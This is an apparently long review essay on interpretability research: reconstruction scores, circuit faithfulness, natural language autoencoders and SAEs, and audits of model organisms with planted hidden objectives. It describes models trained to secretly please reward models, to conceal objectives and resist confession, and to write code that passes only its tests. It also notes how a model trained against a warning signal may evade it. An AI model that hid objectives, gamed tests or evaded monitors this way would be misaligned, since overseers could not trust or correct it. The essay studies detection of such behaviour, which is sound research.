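Researchers who want to explain a model completely call their programme ambitious interpretability. Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself and not the company, argues for it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each printout and may build up a misleading picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

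People at Anthropic have had similar hopes. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described his team's work as a foundation for larger aims. The immediate obstacle was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should ultimately produce a map whose parts and connections are understandable and hold for every input, though each of their own graphs holds for only one prompt.

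The pragmatic camp complains that reconstruction scores can rise for years without anyone learning what the scores are good for. Gao's answer is to keep making the scores stricter. For example, a researcher could take a feature labelled "airport names", use only the label to predict how active the feature is on each word, and put those predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the model still works well, both the label and the reconstruction must be accurate. (Natural language autoencoders apply a similar idea to whole activations.) Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to start with weaker ones.

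Gao does see progress. The 2022 circuit for "Mary" and "John" had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, these explanations are of new models that the team trained to be easy to explain, with most connections set to zero. Gao guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models.

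One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is attainable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. Good approximate arguments are difficult too, partly because when researchers disable one component, others may take over its work. The commenter still wants people to pursue much of this research, and another commenter gives a good reason to do so. If developers train a model against a simple warning signal, the model may learn to avoid triggering the signal while keeping the bad behaviour. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade.

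### An objective in a thousandth of the variance

Ruling something out doesn't always require explaining everything. A doctor can rule out a broken wrist with an X-ray, without explaining the rest of the patient, because doctors know what a break looks like. If researchers knew what every harmful objective looked like inside a model, they could check for those patterns and ignore everything else. The requirement to explain everything is more convincing for a claim that a model is aligned, because that claim has to cover harmful objectives of every kind and researchers don't know what they all look like. But if the requirement holds, a partial explanation may not be worth much.

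Suppose the assistant's loyalty to Corvane lies along one direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Suppose also that this direction carries 0.1% of the variance. A tool with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, 200 times the objective's share, so it could miss the objective completely. If someone then improved the tool to capture the objective perfectly, its score would rise to 0.801.

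It is possible to work out what score would be enough. If a direction carries a share *p* of the variance, then the share of that direction's variance that the tool captures is at least

1 − (1 − FVE) / *p*

because the error along one direction can't be larger than the total error. With *p* = 0.001, this guarantees nothing until FVE exceeds 0.999, and FVE has to reach 0.9995 before it guarantees even half of the signal. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* reconstruct neuron outputs and not whole activations, so the comparison is rough, but their errors of 11.5% and 21.7% are about 115 and 217 times the size of such an objective.

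This is a worst case, and a tool with a much lower score might capture the direction very well. A serious objective might also involve more than one direction. A model that plans towards a goal, waits for opportunities and hides its reasons presumably needs a fair amount of machinery. Some of that machinery would probably be in the part that researchers can explain, though the FVE doesn't establish this.

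Supporters of coverage can reply that variance is the wrong thing to measure. The direction may be small, but it strongly affects which airline comes first. If it accounts for 90% of the assistant's preference for Corvane, an explanation that leaves it out should score about 10% on that behaviour, however high its FVE. Researchers could weight every part of a model by its causal effect, or give more weight to the parts that matter for safety.

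It is hard to choose which effects to count. A researcher who measures effects on airline rankings already suspects those rankings, and coverage was supposed to work without prior suspicions. Loss recovered and the attribution-graph scores avoid this problem by counting effects on the model's output in general, but ordinary predictions then dominate the scores. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most probable outputs. An explanation of that part could score well on likely outputs but reveal little about unlikely ones. An objective that is dormant on the test text, such as writing insecure code only when the date is in 2024, has no effect to count.

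As a compromise, researchers could weight the measure by situation, demanding especially high coverage when a model is handling money, writing security code or working on the systems that monitor it. This would require guessing where harm might occur, which is much easier than guessing the model's objectives.

Even perfect reconstruction might not be enough. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects to enumerative safety because deception might be diffuse, in which case even a full list of features might not include a deceptive one. The travel assistant, for example, could have harmless features for airline names, commission and the top of a list, but no feature for favouring Corvane. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that if researchers divide a model into the wrong parts, perfect descriptions of those parts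 won't add up to an explanation of the whole.

### Disputes over circuit scores

Scores that weight components by their effects require researchers to intervene in the model, and the results can depend heavily on how they do it. An earlier analysis, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, re-examined the circuit for "Mary" and "John" and found that its score changed with the order of the names in the prompt and with the way of averaging. For example, suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 10 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, and the circuit does so by 9 points and 0.2 points. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 84%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 55%.

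Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score at least picks the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model. The score was

faithfulness = −(average KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's)

where KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they match. To run a circuit alone, the researchers replaced the signals from outside it with signals recorded on other prompts, with averages or with zeros. They then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always using signals from other prompts for this check. (On one task they checked whether the answer was correct.)

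Four automatic methods for finding circuits were run on four tasks in ordinary language models. With signals from other prompts as replacements, the circuit that did worse on the new prompts got the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. With zeros as replacements, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%. Two other faithfulness scores had similar problems.

Geng and colleagues attribute the ranking errors to the replacement signals. A circuit's components normally receive input from the rest of the model. When that input is replaced, a circuit may score well because it works well with unusual input, not because it explains the model better. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 combinations for each. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the corrections held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about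 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

The result is less damaging than it looks from the percentages. When signals were replaced with those from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit lowered performance by only one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also expected, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer. The check on new prompts also ran each circuit with replaced signals, so it doesn't show the true mechanism directly either. The results from replacing signals with zeros are more worrying. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made their own variants of a known circuit for completing a range of years. The worse variant scored higher on faithfulness in 53.4% of pairs, and choosing it lowered performance by an average of 25.5 points.

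Which tool looks better can also depend on the kind of score used. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares an ordinary SAE with a "nested" one, in which some features describe a whole turn of a conversation and others describe single pieces of text. The nested SAE was slightly worse at reconstruction, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162, but it had the best completeness and replacement scores. An AI judge found that descriptions of features averaged over the whole turn gave the fuller account of a text in 87.9% of comparisons. But when the judge used these descriptions to pick the text from ten candidates, it succeeded only 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the strongest features on individual pieces of text. The averaged features captured the general character of a text but lost its distinctive details, which might well include a preference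 for Corvane.

Developers may also want to reuse an explanation when they update a model, which requires showing that both versions contain the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested claims of this kind on models they had trained to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They knew the rules behind every proof, so they could vary the method of comparison while keeping the task the same. They compared a normal model with one in which 75% of the connections were zero, and listed the ten most important attention heads in each circuit. The overlap, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.666, the score two lists would get if they shared eight of their ten heads.

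However, many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken the ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the models and circuits had not changed. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

Some of Sheng and Fu's findings were much more robust. The same training conditions produced larger circuits regardless of how they extracted the circuits. They also removed the components that appeared in the circuits for proofs with several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on the multi-rule proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. They recommend that anyone reporting a circuit state how they extracted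 it, how they broke ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

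## Whether better reconstruction brings better detection

Developers who report how well a tool reconstructs a model's activations usually want the score to count as evidence about detection. To test whether it does, researchers can compare copies of one tool saved during training to see whether the later ones, which reconstruct better, also reveal more. They can also compare finished tools to see whether the one with the best reconstruction helps auditors most. So far, reconstruction and usefulness have mostly improved together early in training, but among finished tools the reconstruction score has been a poor guide to which one an auditor should use.

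Natural language autoencoders are the best place to start, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured both reconstruction and audit success for the same method.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

An NLA uses two copies of the model. The verbaliser writes descriptions of activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. The verbaliser normally takes words as input, so the researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt in place of the numbers for one word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

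At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore starts with a supervised stage, the "warm start":

1. The researchers run passages of text through the original model, cut each one off at a random point, and record the activation there.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same passage and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. It sees the text but not the activation.
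3. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After that, nobody supplies a correct description. Reinforcement learning takes over, and in the version for open models each round goes like this:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation *h*.
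2. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation *ĥ*, and the description earns a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².
3. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the ones that earned most. A penalty keeps it close to the style it learned from Claude's summaries.
4. The reconstructor adjusts so that its next attempts land closer to *h*.

FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of rounds by about the same factor. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

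The reward is for reducing reconstruction error, whether or not a description is true or mentions anything an auditor cares about. Suppose again that activations lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, that the NLA's error is 10, and that the travel assistant's loyalty to Corvane accounts for 0.1% of the variance. Conveying the loyalty perfectly would reduce the error to 9.95. If the verbaliser could instead reduce it to 9 by quoting the end of the customer's message in the same number of words, training would favour the quotation.

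### One tool as it trains

To find out whether descriptions become more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose five tasks in which they could anticipate what an activation contained. In one kind of task, the conversation revealed something about the user, such as their gender or occupation, and a good description would mention it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), though some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results are useful for comparing versions of an NLA but don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader would miss.

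A hidden objective is a better test of that. The researchers also trained an NLA on the model that secretly tries to please reward models. They gave the model nine prompts, such as "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe, and counted terms related to the objective in the NLA's descriptions. The count generally rose over training, and some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study. The count also spiked about halfway through, which the researchers could not explain.

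This is evidence for a link, but weaker than it looks. FVE rises for as long as training goes well, so it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily during training. For example, writing quality declined steadily in the same project, but that doesn't mean worse writing helps auditors.

Better evidence comes from changing what the NLA reconstructs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA's descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. Reinforcement learning on activation differences improved the results, including on models left out of that training.

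The bound from the previous section suggests why this might work. A secret that makes up 0.1% of an activation could make up a large share of the difference between two models' activations, because most of what the models have in common cancels out. If its share were 50%, an FVE of 0.8 would guarantee that the reconstruction captured at least 60% of the secret, whereas at 0.1% the same score guarantees nothing. But an auditor needs a version of the model from before it acquired the objective. Developers keep earlier versions, but they may not know which ones predate the objective.

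With ordinary NLAs, the link weakens as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their scores rose over the first 100 rounds and that some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Two others stayed flat after the early gains. One measured how well the descriptions revealed the age group of a blog's author. The other measured whether they showed that a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

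Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different cause for each pattern:

- If a score stays flat, the activation may not contain any more of the information. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, and activations may carry little information about that.
- If a score falls, details that help reconstruction more may have displaced the information.
- If a score keeps rising, as it did for secret words, the information helps reconstruction and the verbaliser is still learning to report it.

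A developer who sees FVE rise can't tell which of these applies to an undiscovered objective. Secret words are an encouraging case because the model has learned to withhold them, which is one way they resemble hidden objectives. But a model playing a game about the word "moon" has good reason to represent "moon" strongly just before it answers, while a travel assistant may have no such reason to represent Corvane until someone asks about flights.

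Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also retrained several versions of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. All of them did better than a model trained to answer the questions without first being trained to describe activations. However, more reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did better than the later ones.

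SAEs show a similar gap between reconstruction and what the tool has learned. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from several random starting points and checked whether they learned the same features. On a small model that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. At that point, the features from different runs matched no better than random ones would. Agreement between runs kept growing for more than 1,000 further passes. Stopping training when reconstruction levelled off would have produced an SAE whose features depended largely on chance.

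### Audits with an NLA and without one

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, carry out full audits of the model that pleases reward models. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. Anthropic reports that with an NLA, and without access to the data that implanted the objective, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools.

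That is at least a fourfold improvement in identifying the motive behind the model's behaviour, but the agent still failed in more than five out of six audits. When it succeeded, it had typically got the model to do something odd, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then found descriptions of the activations that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, and did not significantly increase the number the agent found.

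The comparison is between having an NLA and having none, so it can't show that a higher FVE would have raised the success rate. Testing that would have required giving the agent better and worse versions of the same NLA. The SAE described earlier was also trained to reconstruct activations, at the same layer and on similarly generic text, but it did not reliably help the agent. Training a tool to reconstruct activations is therefore not enough to make it useful in an audit.

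The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. They also tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, where they had trained the NLAs for the five tasks. Descriptions from the later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know where to look might easily have picked the later layer. FVE would not have helped them choose, because it measures how well an NLA reconstructs one layer, not whether the objective is visible there.

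The NLA also had an advantage that has little to do with reconstruction. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, even though the NLA's training text never mentioned the study. Some of the revealing descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The test still seems fair, since a developer auditing a real model would also start from a copy of that model, but this advantage makes it harder to attribute the detection to reconstruction.

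The SAE had no such advantage. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments with auditing agents, an SAE helped when its training text included the invented documents, and the agents failed when it did not. A reconstruction score averaged over ordinary text would hardly reflect this difference, because the missing concept almost never appears there.

When the agent could search all of the misaligned model's training data, it did better with an NLA than without one. The NLA did not help when the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. In that case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

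### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A description can reconstruct an activation well without being true, so a high FVE doesn't mean that auditors can believe what they read. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while FVE increased. The warm start prevented this, but the descriptions still made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as FVE rose. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people and other entities and 24% of claims about finer details.

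Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is to be expected, because a reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. A well-known example from the philosophy of language shows how a false description can still identify the right person. Someone at a party can point out "the man drinking champagne" even if the man's glass contains sparkling water.

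In the summer of 2026, researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's published code and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic had used. For the control's warm start, Claude wrote the usual summaries. For the other NLA's, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but completely false. Everything else was the same. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 break the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and check each claim against the passage.

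The control reached an FVE of 0.70, and the NLA with the false start reached 0.68. Yet 99.3% of the latter's claims were implausible, the researchers' term for claims that are untrue of the text. Reinforcement learning raised its share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The control also did badly, with its share falling from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

In one further run, Claude ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. In another, it worked a love of Carthage into the summary itself. Reinforcement learning removed the demand completely within 100 rounds, and after 200 rounds only 0.6% of descriptions expressed any love of Carthage. So training removes words that don't help reconstruction, but it doesn't remove false ones that do.

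The false descriptions were probably useful because they stayed loosely on topic and usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which matters a lot for reconstruction. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the passage still reached an FVE of 0.67. At a reader's suggestion, one of the researchers also tried skipping the summaries and starting from quotations of roughly the last 64 words and word fragments of each passage. The resulting NLA began at 0.19, against 0.35 for a new control, and ended at 0.67, about the same as the control. Its descriptions were mostly loose imitations of the passage. The researcher had put this together quickly and was not very confident in it, but it supports the conclusion that very different kinds of text can achieve almost the same score.

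It is unclear how much of this applies to the best NLAs. The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate with a lower FVE of about 0.61. Nobody used the NLA with the false start in an audit, either. Anthropic's audits showed that an NLA can get most details wrong and still help an auditor if the theme is right and keeps recurring. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and try to confirm findings by other methods.

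This works better for objectives that are themes, such as "exploits the known biases of reward models", than for those that are details, such as "prefers Corvane". An NLA might correctly convey that the travel assistant is promoting a sponsor but name the wrong airline.

Other tests examined whether reconstruction could at least help separate true claims from false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones worsened reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to check claims one at a time. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. The NLA scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but only about 2% of the replacements made a noticeable difference. That figure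 is a lower bound, because the method often missed information that was known to be present. Still, the general subject of the text seems to account for most of the score.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an NLA's own reconstructor choose between an activation's true description and another one. When the alternative described a different conversation, the reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the true description with a single claim changed, it was correct only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. An auditor usually faces the harder kind of choice. For example, they may already know that an activation comes from a conversation about flights, and need to know whether the assistant is comparing prices honestly.

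Researchers can make descriptions more truthful with little change in reconstruction. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports a test on Qwen 3.6-27B. Ordinary training improved reconstruction, raising FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but about 90% of the specific claims still had no support in the text, and AI judges preferred the later descriptions to the earlier ones only 54.5% of the time. Training then continued for 800 steps with an added reward for names and numbers that appeared in the text. The share of names and numbers that did appear there rose from 12% to 42%, and the judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6% of the time, while FVE barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. The test covers only one model, and its check for names and numbers is crude because it counts only exact matches.

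### Choosing between finished tools

The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three Claude NLAs throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the comparison is hard to interpret because the models themselves differ. Opus 4.6 is the most capable of the three, so it may represent more about the user or write better descriptions. FVE also measures error relative to the variance of each model's own activations, so an FVE of 0.6 on one model need not mean as much information as 0.6 on another.

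Comparing designs on a single model avoids this problem. Bazzani and Mossing let an NLA read 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once while still reconstructing only one of them. This version did about as well as the original or better on their tests, and it was better at revealing six secret words that showed up most clearly in the early layers. Also requiring it to reconstruct more layers brought no clear benefit.

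They also tried a design that read activations from 12 consecutive positions in the text. Its FVE was about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or word fragments) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original design. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached 0.64. Copying text the auditor can already read could therefore account for much of a respectable FVE. The copying did not seem to do much harm on their tests.

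SAEs provide more evidence of this kind because researchers have trained so many. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this predicts how well SAEs do on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including whether single features matched recognisable concepts and whether one fact in the model could be changed without affecting related facts. For example, they tried to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing its knowledge that people there speak French.

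Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, were slightly worse at reconstruction than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size.

One reason is feature absorption. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use one fewer active feature for pigs by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead of "pig" and "mammal". The reconstruction is no worse, but the second feature no longer means what its label suggests. In the travel assistant, a feature that seems to track airline recommendations might switch off whenever the airline is Corvane.

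*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of the tests in SAEBench, partly by using artificial activations built from 16,000 known features, so that an SAE's true quality can be calculated. It concludes that researchers should stop using two of the tests and that the others are noisier than people had assumed. Matryoshka SAEs had done best on both of the rejected tests, so the case for them now rests on three measures instead of five. This weakens the evidence that other designs are better, but it doesn't restore confidence in reconstruction. In another experiment with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

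SAEs can score well even on a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction scores, and AI judges found their features about equally easy to explain. The same control revealed the problem with the saliency maps. SAEs may still find something in trained models, but these scores can't show that they have.

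In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE classifiers on a task closer to detection: recognising harmful intent in kinds of user request that were missing from the training data. The classifiers did worse than linear probes, which look for a single direction in the activations and need much less computation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better, but this did not seem to make their probes reliably better.

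The better detector in DeepMind's test was a linear probe, which reconstructs nothing and so had essentially no coverage. However, a probe needs labelled examples, which people can supply for harmful requests because they can recognise them, but not for an objective nobody has thought of. To find such an objective, an auditor needs a tool that can turn up something unexpected, and NLAs and SAEs are both attempts to build one. The evidence so far gives little reason to choose between such tools by how well they reconstruct activations.

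## What else moves a discovery rate besides interpretability

The rate at which auditors find planted objectives can rise for reasons unrelated to understanding a model's internals. Auditors might make more attempts, get better access to the training data, ask more questions or face a more lenient grader. They would need to account for these factors if reconstruction scores are a poor guide to which tool to use and they choose tools by discovery rate instead.

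### More attempts with the same tools

In July 2025 Anthropic had an AI agent investigate the model that secretly tries to please reward models. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It identified the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on an early idea. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

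The tools were the same both times. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

which is already 43% for four attempts. Pooling is harder than this because something has to recognise which finding is right, but the sum shows how quickly repetition can raise a rate. Anthropic had found a better way to organise an audit, which is useful, but it had not got any better at interpreting activations. Both figures may also be somewhat flattering, since Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

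### Finding the documents instead of the objective

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which looks through training data by meaning, were key to winning the game. But the SAE helped only if its own training data included the invented documents about the Oxford study.

If an SAE's training text includes many documents about the biases of reward models, the SAE may well learn a feature for them. The passages that activate this feature most strongly would then come from the invented documents. The agent could ask for a recipe, notice that the feature is active when chocolate appears, look up those passages, and read a description of the objective it is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used like this is mostly a complicated way of searching the training data.

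Finding an objective with an SAE takes more than searching documents, because the feature also has to be active when the model acts on its objective. An ordinary document search wouldn't reveal that. But the success rate doesn't separate what the documents contribute from what the feature's activity contributes. The two could be told apart with an objective that no document describes, such as one that a model pieced together from hints scattered through its training data. A search would then have nothing to retrieve, and an SAE might never have learned a feature for the objective.

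The three winning human teams in the original game took a similar route, finding the training documents about reward-model biases. The losing team could only query the model. The wins were good evidence that people with access to the training data could audit this model, but weaker evidence that they could interpret its activations.

More data doesn't always help. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that could search only the first stage of training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment came from the later stages, so when they had that data, they mostly searched it instead of the first stage, which contained the invented documents.

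### One benchmark, four kinds of model

Results from a single model organism can't show how much they depend on the way researchers made it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made four versions of a model for each of 14 behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising work only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic.

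All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter version of the training. In the milder version, the model imitated answers from which another AI had removed any confession. The stricter version, which uses a method called KTO, added examples of confessions to avoid, written by a Claude model playing the same character.

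The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write up to 25,000 tokens before settling on its ten guesses. Each set of tools went through 896 audits, with 16 runs on each of 56 models, but these covered only 14 behaviours.

The best tool scored 58.0%, compared with 35.5% for chat, but little of that gain came from new access to the model. The tool uses text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of replying to a user. Text completion was no better than chat when the agent had to write the text itself. It improved on chat only when an auxiliary AI model wrote up to 100 openings at once and returned all the results. Prefilling and having the model write the user's next message showed the same pattern. All three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0% without the auxiliary model, and between 51.6% and 58.0% with it.

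The auxiliary model also helped in other ways. The material it returned did not count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so the agent could read far more of the model's output within that limit. The auxiliary model's instructions also included a clue, missing from the agent's instructions, that the planted behaviour related to general AI safety concerns. Some of the 22.5 points may therefore come from more sampling and a better idea of where to look.

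White-box tools did well or badly depending on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Model learned its behaviour from | Training against confession | Average change from five white-box tools | Text completion with an auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Imitation | About zero | Modest gain over chat |
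| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Across the four groups, the white-box changes average out to roughly zero. Looking inside models appeared to help auditors in the first group and hinder them in the last, so a researcher who tested only one group could have reached either conclusion. The averages also combine very different tools. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, were among the best. Steering the model towards honesty hurt results on every kind of model.

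Audit success in general also depended heavily on the kind of model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the first and easiest group and 22.2% on the last and hardest, a bigger difference than the best tool made. A laboratory could therefore more than double its discovery rate by switching from the hardest models to the easiest. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group is most like the models developers will have to audit in future.

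### Evidence that an agent does not use

Besides full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues ran quicker tests of the tools in isolation. In one, they asked an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour whether a tool's output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well in tests like this could still fail to help the auditing agent.

Part of this tool-to-agent gap probably comes from hindsight. A judge who knows that the travel assistant favours Corvane will notice a feature for airline loyalty schemes, but an auditor who doesn't know may see one odd feature among hundreds. In another test, without this advantage, the researchers gave all of a tool's output to a fresh copy of Haiku, which had to make ten guesses from it without investigating further.

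The rest of the gap comes from how agents behave during an audit. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Text completion reliably revealed some behaviours with an auxiliary model, but the agent working without one succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When the agent could write the start of the audited model's reply, it often wrote something the model would have said anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues, writing about an earlier version of the benchmark, describe agents that used a productive tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation.

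A tool can also make an agent worse at things it does well unaided. One set of tools gave the agent summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, had held with the model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries spent those questions on ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. With the summaries, the agent identified the model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

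Honesty steering often led the models to confess to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

The strongest result for SAEs came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it also had a list of active SAE features. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and noticed that it opposed regulation of AI in particular. The agent was using the tool as intended, taking a subject from the features and confirming it through conversation.

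Even so, other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs each with prefilling and with text completion using an auxiliary model. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including the filter that decides which SAE features the agent sees. The filter takes the 50 most active features at each point in the text, then uses Haiku to remove those about grammar or formatting and any group without a clear common theme. The 8 successes in 16 runs therefore reflect the SAE, its labels and this filter together.

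On another model, the agents had good evidence but did not use it to find the planted behaviour, which was to write code that passed only the specific tests it would face and present it as a complete solution. The SAE revealed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but did not check whether the model was writing its answers to fit the tests.

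A high discovery rate can be as hard to interpret as a low one, because it may come mostly from a helpful filter or from an auxiliary model that does the agent's work.

### What counts as finding it

An audit's result also depends on its rules. In *AuditBench*, the agent is told that the model definitely has a planted behaviour and is encouraged to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many. It succeeds if one candidate matches, even if all the others are wrong.

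Extra guesses can raise a discovery rate a lot. If each of ten independent guesses had a 3% chance of matching by luck, at least one would match 26% of the time. The real benchmark is stricter than this suggests because the grader rejects vague answers. The odds also vary by behaviour, and a lucky guess about flattery is much more likely than one about Russia. To estimate the effect, researchers could give the same agent an ordinary copy of Llama, with no planted behaviour, and compare the agent's ten guesses with each of the 14 planted behaviours.

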